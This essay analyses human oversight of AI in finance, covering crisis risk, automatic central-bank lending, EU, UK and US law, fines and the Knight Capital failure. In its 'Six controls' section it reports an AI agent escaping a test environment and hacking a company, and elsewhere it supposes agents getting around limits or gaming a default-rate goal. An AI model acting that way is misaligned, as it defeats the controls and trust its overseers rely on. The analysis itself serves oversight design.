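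A good record in calm times reveals very little about this weakness. Suppose one trading day in a thousand is a crisis day, and the treasurer has watched the AI perform well for three years, or about 750 trading days. The chance that those years included no crisis day is 0.999 to the power of 750, or about 47%. Crisis days tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher. The treasurer may therefore never have seen how the AI performs on the kind of day that could make the bank fail.

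Meanwhile, the AI's good record leads the bank to give it larger decisions and cut the staff who could check it, and the people who remain are more prone to automation bias. Wrong-way risk can also build up through prices. Danielsson and Uthemann mention AI systems that set margins, the deposits that traders must put up against possible losses. If such a system has seen mostly calm markets and sets margins too low, traders can afford bigger positions, so the total at risk is greatest where the system has underestimated the danger.

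Human experts haven't seen the next crisis either, and they have missed many earlier ones. The case for human oversight is that people can sometimes reason about a situation that has no precedent, as the car-loan underwriters may have done in the pandemic. But those underwriters had days or weeks to adjust, and in a crisis that lasts an hour, even a person who reasons better than the AI may not finish in time.

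### Lending by rule

When banks run, the central bank usually lends them cash so that they don't have to sell assets. Traditionally, its officials decide when to lend, to whom and on what terms. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that keeping humans in the loop for this response "may even be counterproductive" and could make crises more likely and more severe.

The argument is that a bank's AI considers the expected official response when deciding whether to join a run. If it predicts that help will arrive too late, its best option is to get out immediately, before the central bank has begun to respond.

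In the earlier example of a market with only AI investors, the threshold is 40%. Suppose central-bank lending would cut the loss from staying through a crisis from 2 to 1. If investors are certain of that help, the threshold falls to 25%. If they see only an even chance that a committee will approve it in time, the threshold falls to 33%. A system that can withstand 30% of its investors leaving would therefore be safe if help were certain, but would suffer a run if investors saw only an even chance of it, even if every committee member would have voted to lend.

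The problem in this example is that investors are unsure whether help will come. A committee could solve it if investors firmly expected it to act within minutes, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a process built around human deliberation can be that fast. They recommend "triggered facilities", in which the central bank would announce in advance that it will lend automatically, without a human decision, once certain market indicators reach set levels. Large firms other than banks might also have access. If AI systems take into account that the central bank will step in after prices fall by a given amount, strategies that pay only after a bigger fall become pointless.

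One drawback of promising central bank help is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose banks then hold less cash, so the system can withstand only 20% of investors leaving instead of 30%. That is below the 25% threshold, so the run happens even though the central bank has lent a great deal of money. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit the problem with collateral (assets that the borrower pledges) and haircuts, under which the central bank lends less than the collateral is worth. A 10% haircut means lending £90 million against £100 million of bonds. But a haircut chosen in calm times may be too small in a crisis. If the borrower fails and the bonds sell for only £80 million, the public loses £10 million.

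Firms can also game a trigger. If lending started when government bond prices fell 5% in an hour, a firm that badly needed cash would have a reason to sell a few more bonds once the fall reached 4.8%. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that another automatic safeguard, the trading halts that exchanges use to stop sudden crashes, has contained the swings caused by high-frequency trading, but they suspect that AI will anticipate such rules and find ways around them. The same objection applies to their own proposal. A central bank could prevent gaming by keeping its trigger secret, but the promise of lending keeps investors from running only if they can count on it.

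Deciding where to set the trigger is also hard. If it is too high, the money arrives after the damage is done. A low trigger would have the central bank lending during false alarms, but this does fairly little harm because a sound borrower with good collateral repays, which is an argument for setting it low. No level helps if the crisis starts in a market that the trigger doesn't cover, so officials would still need the power to lend at their own discretion.

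Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's own AI tests possible interventions by querying private firms' AI systems about how they would react. It then carries out the best one, either automatically or with a human on the loop. This is hard to reconcile with their account of wrong-way risk, because it would give AI one of the largest decisions in finance on the kind of day it has learned least about. A fixed trigger is cruder, but people can at least read and debate it beforehand.

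Whether the people who write a rule for automatic lending in a crisis still exercise oversight depends on what they can change afterwards. They make their decision months earlier, so they can't notice when it is wrong for a particular crisis. But they have more time than a committee in a crisis, so they can test the rule against past crises and ask how a firm would cheat. Giving an official a kill switch to stop the lending restores some oversight, but also some of the doubt that makes investors pull their money out.

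A central bank could avoid part of this trade-off by making the automatic loans overnight only, up to an announced limit. Officials could then decide in the morning whether to renew them, for whom and at what interest rate. A mistaken loan would last one night, unless the borrower failed before repaying it.

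## Can the law keep human oversight from being competed away?

Unlike a bank's own promise, a law also binds the bank's rivals. In the two-bank game, each bank dropped review whatever the other did, and both ended up with £8 million a year instead of £10 million. If the law makes both keep their reviewers, neither loses customers by obeying. But a bank will obey for commercial reasons only if breaking the rule costs more than it brings in.

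### How large a fine?

A bank that drops human review while its rival keeps it gains £3 million a year. Suppose the regulator catches one in ten offenders each year and fines each of them £40 million. The expected penalty is £4 million a year, so breaking the rule loses money. If the regulator catches only one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to £2 million and breaking the rule is profitable.

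| Expected penalty | Profit from dropping review if the rival keeps it (keeping earns 10) | Profit from dropping review if the rival drops it (keeping earns 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 8 | Both banks drop review |
| 2 (a fine of 40, one in twenty caught) | 11 | 6 | At least one bank drops review |
| 4 (a fine of 40, one in ten caught) | 9 | 4 | Both banks keep review |

With a fine of £40 million, the regulator has to catch at least 7.5% of offenders a year. If it can catch only 5%, the fine has to exceed £60 million. A supervisor whose job is to keep banks solvent may hesitate to impose a fine equal to six years of this bank's profit, even though large fines are cheaper than inspectors. The fine may also arrive years later, when shareholders pay it and the executive who saved the money has left.

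The bank could also keep its officers and give each of them two hundred files a day, an option the table leaves out. Suppose this captures £2.5 million of the £3 million gain, and the regulator detects it only one time in fifty. The expected penalty is then £0.8 million, and the bank is £1.7 million better off than if it obeyed. Reviewers who don't read the files are harder to detect than the absence of reviewers. A fine large enough to stop banks from abolishing review may therefore push them into nominal oversight, which is roughly what happened under American law with foreclosure affidavits.

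### What the EU asks of a lender

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not AI that assesses companies. If the bakery were in Lyon, the Act would protect a baker who borrowed in her own name, but probably not one who borrowed through a limited company. The high-risk list also omits liquidity management and trading, where mistakes can bring down a bank.

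The Act splits the duty of oversight between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

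None of this requires anyone to read the baker's file. The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, in proportion to its risks, so a bank might comply by having a trained employee monitor a stream of automated decisions and halt it if necessary. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers set no similar requirement for refused loans.

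That flexibility helps because a law that forced officers to read every file could increase errors once the AI was good enough. But it also leaves plenty of room for nominal oversight. For example, Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. The clinicians who followed an AI's wrong knee diagnoses later denied that it had misled them, so a warning in a training course may not achieve much.

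Financial firms also get a concession. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law automatically fulfils the AI Act's duty to monitor the system's operation. This avoids two sets of paperwork, but makes the quality of monitoring depend on the bank's existing supervisor. The bank must still assign capable people to oversee the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), noted in its guide to human oversight that the European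 standard on the subject was still being developed in December 2025. The delay is understandable, but banks will have had more than a year of rapid AI adoption before the duties apply, and some will by then have lost the staff the duties require.

Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. If dropping substantive oversight saves the bank €3 million a year, that fine deters it only if the chance of being caught is more than one in twenty. A lender with a turnover of €100 million faces at most €15 million, so for the same saving the chance of being caught must be more than one in five. For small firms and start-ups, the lower of the two limits applies. An online lender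 with a turnover of €20 million would risk only €600,000, which would not deter it from saving €1 million a year even if it were certain to be caught. The Act's fines are therefore the smallest threat to newcomers that never had loan officers, which are the firms most likely to undercut everyone else.

### When a score is already a decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives Europeans some protection. Under Article 22, individuals have the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the customer obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

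A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by hiring someone to click "accept" and arguing that a person had made the decision. European data protection authorities have long advised that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the rules on automated decisions. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the bureau could claim it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain the score.

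This is close to Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that an adviser whose advice nobody can refuse effectively makes the decision. The court looked at what happened in practice, and the German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. But the ruling doesn't set a threshold for relying too strongly on a score. A lender whose officers depart from the score in one case in ten could plausibly argue either way.

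Britain has legislated a similar test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

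The same Act made solely automated decisions easier to use. For most kinds of data, a British lender may now let software decide alone if it informs customers and lets them make their case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

This may reduce nominal review, because a bank that can lawfully admit that nobody made a decision gains less from pretending that a person did. But fewer people may look at a decision before it takes effect. The Act also does little to protect the bank's own soundness, since customers appeal against refusals but not against loans they should never have been given.

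### Making a manager responsible

British financial regulation makes particular people responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

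The regime addresses a weakness of corporate fines, which fall on shareholders while the executive keeps the bonus earned from the savings. Managers remain liable after they leave. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly assessed whether its IT supplier was ready.

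The case did not involve AI, but a manager who buys a lending system could easily make the same mistake. 81% of British firms told the Bank of England that they rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about outside AI. Abarca's fine was small compared with an executive's pay, though the damage to a career can be much greater. The regime also relies on a standard of what is reasonable to restrain competition, but competition can lower that standard. If every bank gives its officers two hundred files a day, a manager can say that this is normal practice.

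### The newest systems fall outside US guidance

American bank regulators have moved toward lighter rules. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on model risk management, which dated from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

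A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads a bakery's accounts and drafts the credit memo, even though the agent's mistakes may be harder to find.

The agent is still regulated. In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies also warn that they may act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Their general power over unsafe practices comes from statute, so it doesn't depend on whether a tool counts as a model under the guidance. Lending laws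 also require a lender that turns down a consumer to be able to give specific reasons, whatever software it used.

The guidance contains one of the better official descriptions of substantive oversight. It recommends "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing within the bank to bring about changes. An officer who clears two hundred files a day would lack the standing, and probably the expertise and independence too. But the agencies apply the idea to the model, not to each decision, and they don't require it. They also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. A bank that is losing customers to a faster rival will often consider its needs urgent.

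The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mostly for generative and agentic systems. It calls them "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can initiate payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. OCC staff used AI to help prepare the framework, which states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

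Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the OCC's framework describes a human on the loop as someone who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. This description would exclude a person who is watching too many decisions to stop any of them. However, the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. An examiner can ask whether the person has the practical ability to intervene, but a bank does not violate the framework if that ability is missing.

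In terms of the two-bank game, the expected penalty for ignoring the guidance itself is zero. The deterrent is the chance that an examiner will find a bank's practices unsafe. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that they were stepping up their scrutiny in October. But federal regulators have also made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called for those policies to be scrapped, according to *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (Law360). If examiners ask more questions about AI but their findings have fewer consequences, the expected penalty may not change much.

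### What an inspector can see

All these rules depend on somebody checking compliance. An inspector can easily confirm that a bank employs reviewers, that they attended a course and that their screen has an override button. It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer would have noticed the repair bill in the bakery's accounts and felt able to act on it.

Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 demands a capability, and that "a regulator can verify it no better than a client can". The capability doesn't show in the output as long as the AI is right, and it decays fastest when the AI is good, because reviewers get so little practice at objecting. Inspectors can check only evidence of procedure, which is a poor substitute.

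I would not go quite as far as Bauer, because procedure can at least expose the impossible.

If 50 reviewers share 50,000 decisions a day, they have about 25 seconds for each one. An inspector can work that out from the payroll and the logs without judging anyone's state of mind. The same calculation would have exposed the foreclosure signers. An inspector can use it to prove that oversight is nominal, but not that it is substantive, because an officer with half an hour per file may still accept whatever the AI recommends.

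Logs help less with mistakes that are slow to appear. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a bad loan may take three years to default. Banks may have to keep records longer under financial law. Supervisors also need people who can interpret the logs, and more than half of the supervisors surveyed in 2025 said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools.

American states are trying to make such inspections more systematic. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. With a common list, examiners can compare banks more easily, and every bank can see what paperwork to prepare.

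### Could a contract reveal more than an inspection?

To get around the inspector's problem, Bauer proposes that the seller of an AI service back its claims about human oversight with money. The penalty is a payment that the seller promises by contract and a court enforces, not a regulator's fine.

Suppose a vendor sells a bank a £1 million lending service and says that skilled people stand ready to step in when the AI fails. The bank can't tell whether these people exist. The vendor can offer to pay if the service fails. This offer would cost a bluffing vendor much more than one whose people rescue most failures, so the bank can learn something from the size of the offer that it can't learn from an inspection.

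In the model, the pledge has to satisfy three conditions:

- It must be large enough to make the client whole on average. If the bank can prove only half of all failures, a pledge of £1 million is worth £500,000 per failure, so the vendor has to pledge £2 million.
- The vendor must have enough money or insurance to pay it.
- A court must be willing to enforce it.

As with the regulator's fine, the first condition requires a larger payment when the chance of proof is lower. It becomes harder to meet if the bank checks the service with the same underlying AI model that the vendor uses, because the checker will miss some of the same mistakes. If that lowers the chance of proof from 50% to 40%, the pledge must rise to £2.5 million.

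Bauer's main result comes from the third condition. English courts will enforce a payment larger than the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people behind the AI could be such an interest. But a court can recognise that interest only if there is a market for the capability, and the market exists only if vendors and clients expect courts to enforce these larger payments. Either expectation about the courts can therefore sustain itself. If vendors and clients expect the payments to be enforced, they sign such contracts, which gives courts an interest to protect. If they expect courts to award only the actual loss, vendors can't prove their capability, so clients don't pay for it and courts have no such interest to protect.

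Bauer puts the tipping point for England at about 1.77 times the actual loss. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, vendors can no longer back pledges to pay more than that, and the market can collapse into the bad outcome. Restoring the insurance would not revive the market, at least not for a very long time. In the model, only the bad outcome is possible in the United States, where contract law lacks England's test of legitimate interest.

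A proof checker has verified the core logic, but the conclusions depend on the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data. No court is known to have recognised human capability as a legitimate interest of this kind. Bauer also calculates that the trap can't cost more than redrafting contracts so that the payment no longer counts as a penalty, which makes the trap seem much less alarming.

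The model is most useful for contracts between banks and their AI suppliers, where both sides have lawyers and a failure may be provable. It does little for the baker, who signs whatever contract the bank provides and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Some critics think that mandates for human oversight can do harm even when firms obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. By assuming that people can, the policies make it seem acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise look too flawed. Having a human overseer also makes it easier for those who bought the system to avoid blame.

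Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank that can't justify a fully automated loan refusal can add a human reviewer, which takes the decision outside the article's main restriction. If the reviewer catches very few errors, the applicant loses a legal protection and gets little in return.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

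There are two good replies to Green. First, the claim about human ability is too broad for lending, where officers who had learned something in a meeting, or who could see a pandemic affecting the economy, improved on what software would have done. Second, Green was writing about governments, which often need a justification before they can use an algorithm at all. A private lender needs much less permission, so without the mandate it would probably use the same software without human oversight. But neither reply justifies a mandate that accepts any human as sufficient. Green's demand for evidence would fit banking well, since banks already need approval for some risk models, and a supervisor could ask for proof that the reviewers catch errors before approving a system that relies on them.

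Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

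One of Elish's examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but the job was to watch a machine that almost never needed help, and federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

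A loan officer with two hundred files a day is in a similar position. If a £40,000 loan goes bad, the record shows the officer's approval but not that the bank allowed only about two minutes for the file. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

The law can shift blame from the officer to companies and senior managers. Fines under the AI Act fall on the provider and the bank. British rules hold the senior manager responsible, who sets the officer's workload and can change it. After the robo-signing scandal, the mortgage companies paid the $25 billion settlement. But none of these rules stops a bank from dismissing the officer. A senior manager who has to answer for a vendor's incomprehensible system may also be a crumple zone.

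Removing all responsibility from reviewers would also be a mistake. The Chinese lender's officers made better use of what they learned once the company judged them on the quality of their loans. Elish's argument supports matching responsibility to control, which means holding an officer responsible for ignoring a warning in the file and the bank for leaving no time to read it.

### Will business move to the laxer country?

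National rules can stop a country's banks from gaining an advantage over each other by dropping human review, but a foreign rival may still gain one. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as growing further apart.

Evidence from other bank rules suggests that some business moves to firms the rules don't cover. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied a period when British regulators set capital requirements for each bank they supervised, but not for the local branches of foreign banks. When higher requirements led the regulated banks to lend less, the foreign branches lent more and offset about a third of the reduction, so the requirements were weakened but still reduced lending overall.

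How much lending escapes a rule depends on whether the rule applies by firm or by customer. The capital rule applied by firm, so the foreign branches escaped it. The AI Act applies largely by customer, since it also covers foreign firms when their system's output is used in the EU. A lender that refuses the baker in Lyon has the same duties whether its software runs in Paris or New York. It can avoid them only by giving up French borrowers, which few large lenders would do to save the cost of some reviewers.

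Trading and liquidity management are much easier to move abroad, because a bank can often choose which of its offices buys a bond or holds a position. LIFFE's trading in Bund futures left London within two and a half years of the legal barriers falling. If only one country required human approval of every large trade, the trades and the reviewers' jobs might move abroad while the risk to its own banks remained. A rule for these tasks would need the agreement of the main financial centres, whose laws barely address human oversight of AI in these tasks.

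A version of this problem exists within the United States. Banks can choose between a federal and a state charter and can often switch later, though the law restricts switching by banks in trouble. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. If some states tightened their own rules, a bank that disliked them could try to switch to a federal charter. A rule from Congress could cover both kinds of charter and remove that reason to switch.

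## Can control of the whole process replace review of each decision?

Many firms and regulators now think people should set an AI system's objectives and limits, test it, monitor its results and answer for any harm it does, rather than approve each decision.

At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around a system's outcomes. In February 2026, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and academics, expected the human in the loop to come under more strain as firms moved agents from back-office work into markets, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June, members observed that a human in the loop "may not be practical in all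 contexts" (Bank of England minutes, June 2026) and suggested more wargaming as an alternative, which means simulating bad days to see how systems react to unforeseen events.

Most of these people work for firms that pay for the reviewers or sell the AI, so their doubts about human review are unsurprising. The consortium also doesn't speak for the Bank. But there is a good technical reason for the doubts. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB, in its June draft, called it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, because one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal.

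Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to assess a loan and gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so nearly one assessment in five contains a mistake. Many of those mistakes won't matter. But a loan officer would have to give 200 approvals per loan to review every step, and would see none of the steps by reading only the final memo.

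The FCA's Mills Review describes an "autonomy spectrum" along which people gradually stop doing tasks themselves and instead set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. Some firms may already have begun this shift. CIO Dive cites a survey in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, though a Bank of England survey suggests that autonomy usually means acting within predefined rules.

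In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB still called for risk-based triggers for human approval, as well as more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reports. It dropped its June advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" under adapted personnel rules. JPMorgan Chase had objected to that framing and wanted firms to concentrate on tracing what an agent did and who authorised it. The FSB now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. If a bank tells its loan officers to keep defaults below 2%, they know not to lend a failing business more money just so the business can make its payments. An agent might do that, and its default figures would stay low for a year or two.

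The final version also says more about documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT, and all 12 of its practices remain voluntary.

### Six controls

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent decide small-business loans without a person approving each one. Six kinds of control could replace some of the reviewer's work.

*Limits* prevent the agent from taking certain actions. It might be able to lend up to £50,000 to one borrower and £2 million a day, but not to change a customer's bank details. The consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate the model's reasoning from the actions that follow. The agent proposes a payment, and ordinary software with fixed rules checks it before any money moves. This separation matters because an agent may get around a limit it can access. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI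 company Hugging Face. The FSB suggested in June that firms give agents the fewest permissions they need and restrict their direct access to payment systems. Even a secure limit prevents only extremes, so the agent could still make a bad £40,000 loan.

*Approval thresholds* send some decisions to a person. The obvious trigger is the size of the decision, but an agent that wrongly grants 10,000 credit limits of £500 commits £5 million without reaching a £10,000 threshold, so the bank also needs a trigger based on the running total. The FSB's June draft also suggested requiring approval for steps outside the agent's original task. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the draft, recommended setting controls according to how much authority the system has, how much harm it could do and how quickly, and whether the harm could be reversed. That is sensible, but the bank will naturally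 think first of harm to itself. If the trigger is based on the bank's exposure, an officer reviews loan approvals but not refusals, so nobody reviews the refusal of a bakery whose repair bill the software misread.

*Sampling* means that people review randomly chosen decisions to learn how often the AI is wrong. If the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 decisions contains no errors only about 5% of the time. So 300 clean decisions are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, whether the bank made 10,000 decisions that month or 10 million. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise 60%, they need about 500 clean decisions for the same assurance. Sampling is cheap, but it doesn't correct errors that affect customers outside the sample. It is also almost useless against rare disasters, because the bank would have to review about 300,000 decisions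 to show in the same way that an error happens less than once in 100,000.

*Outcome monitoring* means checking results in bulk, such as default rates, complaints, or refusals in each town. It can reveal a mistake that no single file shows. But loans take time to default, so the bank also has to watch for earlier signs of trouble. The FSB's draft suggests checking which databases an agent opens, since an agent that reads more customer records than it needs may have gone beyond its task. A consortium member thought in February that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. If that is right, the guardrails around outcomes that firms proposed at the roundtables won't be enough.

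*Fallback procedures* determine what happens when the AI fails. An older scoring model might take over, or staff might decide the urgent cases and let the rest wait. Consortium members proposed that firms identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with predefined controls. If a bank adopts process control to eliminate its loan officers, it also loses the staff who could take over when the AI fails.

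A *kill switch* works only if a person or a program uses it in time.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Trading firms stopped having people approve each trade long before generative AI. Instead, they set limits on their algorithms, monitor them and can stop them. In 2012 these controls failed at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

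Knight wrote new code for the system that routed its orders to exchanges so that it could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which began on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares traded, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

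A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. Knight's staff searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these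 positions.

Knight had people on the loop, but its tool for monitoring positions relied entirely on a person watching the screen. The tool neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm when a position grew too large. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to the system that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic block then would have prevented nearly all of the firm's loss. Knight also had no written plan for such an incident, which helps explain why its staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

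The SEC's market-access rule, which had taken effect the year before, already required many of the missing controls. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate another order. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each order. Knight, the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, paid $12 million.

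It is hard to measure whether such controls have worked, because nobody counts the disasters they prevent. A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 provides partial evidence. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the British regulators who later fined the bank £61.6 million. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The hard limits worked where Citigroup had them, but the warnings, which depended on somebody reading them, failed.

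Some members of the Bank's consortium questioned whether AI in markets poses any new risk compared with older trading algorithms. Others replied that AI may respond differently to the same input, and at a larger scale. This variation makes testing harder, because a system that passes a test may later fail the same one. It matters little for a hard limit on order size, because an order for $444 billion would exceed the limit whatever produced it.

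Controlling the whole process instead of reviewing each decision is harder in lending than in trading. A trading error usually shows up within minutes as a strange price, size or position, but a £40,000 loan to a bakery that is about to fail looks just like one to a sound bakery.

### When nobody dares to switch it off

In a crisis, an authority might want to switch AI off, the way an exchange halts trading in a crash. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this would work, because nobody may know how the financial system would function without the AI it relies on. A single bank has a smaller version of the problem. Knight could have stopped sending orders and lost a morning's business, but a bank whose AI manages its cash can't just stop paying, because other banks are waiting for the money. Some members of the consortium worried that a kill switch for a faulty system could also impede payments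 across the financial system. The employee in charge of the switch would have to weigh a disruption that is certain against an error that is only suspected, and most people would want more evidence before using it.

Switches that pause trading can also do harm when many firms use them at once. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, found that many firms' automated systems had paused when prices fell sharply. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they left the market with very few buyers. A halt for everybody worked better. The Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover.

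The best reply to Danielsson and Uthemann is that a bank rarely needs to switch off everything. It could first remove the AI's authority to sell bonds, then its authority to make new payments above £10 million, while ordinary software kept making payments already scheduled. The bank could practise by working without the AI for one morning a month. If that morning goes badly, the bank learns with only moderate disruption that its kill switch is useless. A supervisor could then refuse to let the AI do more until the bank has fixed the switch.

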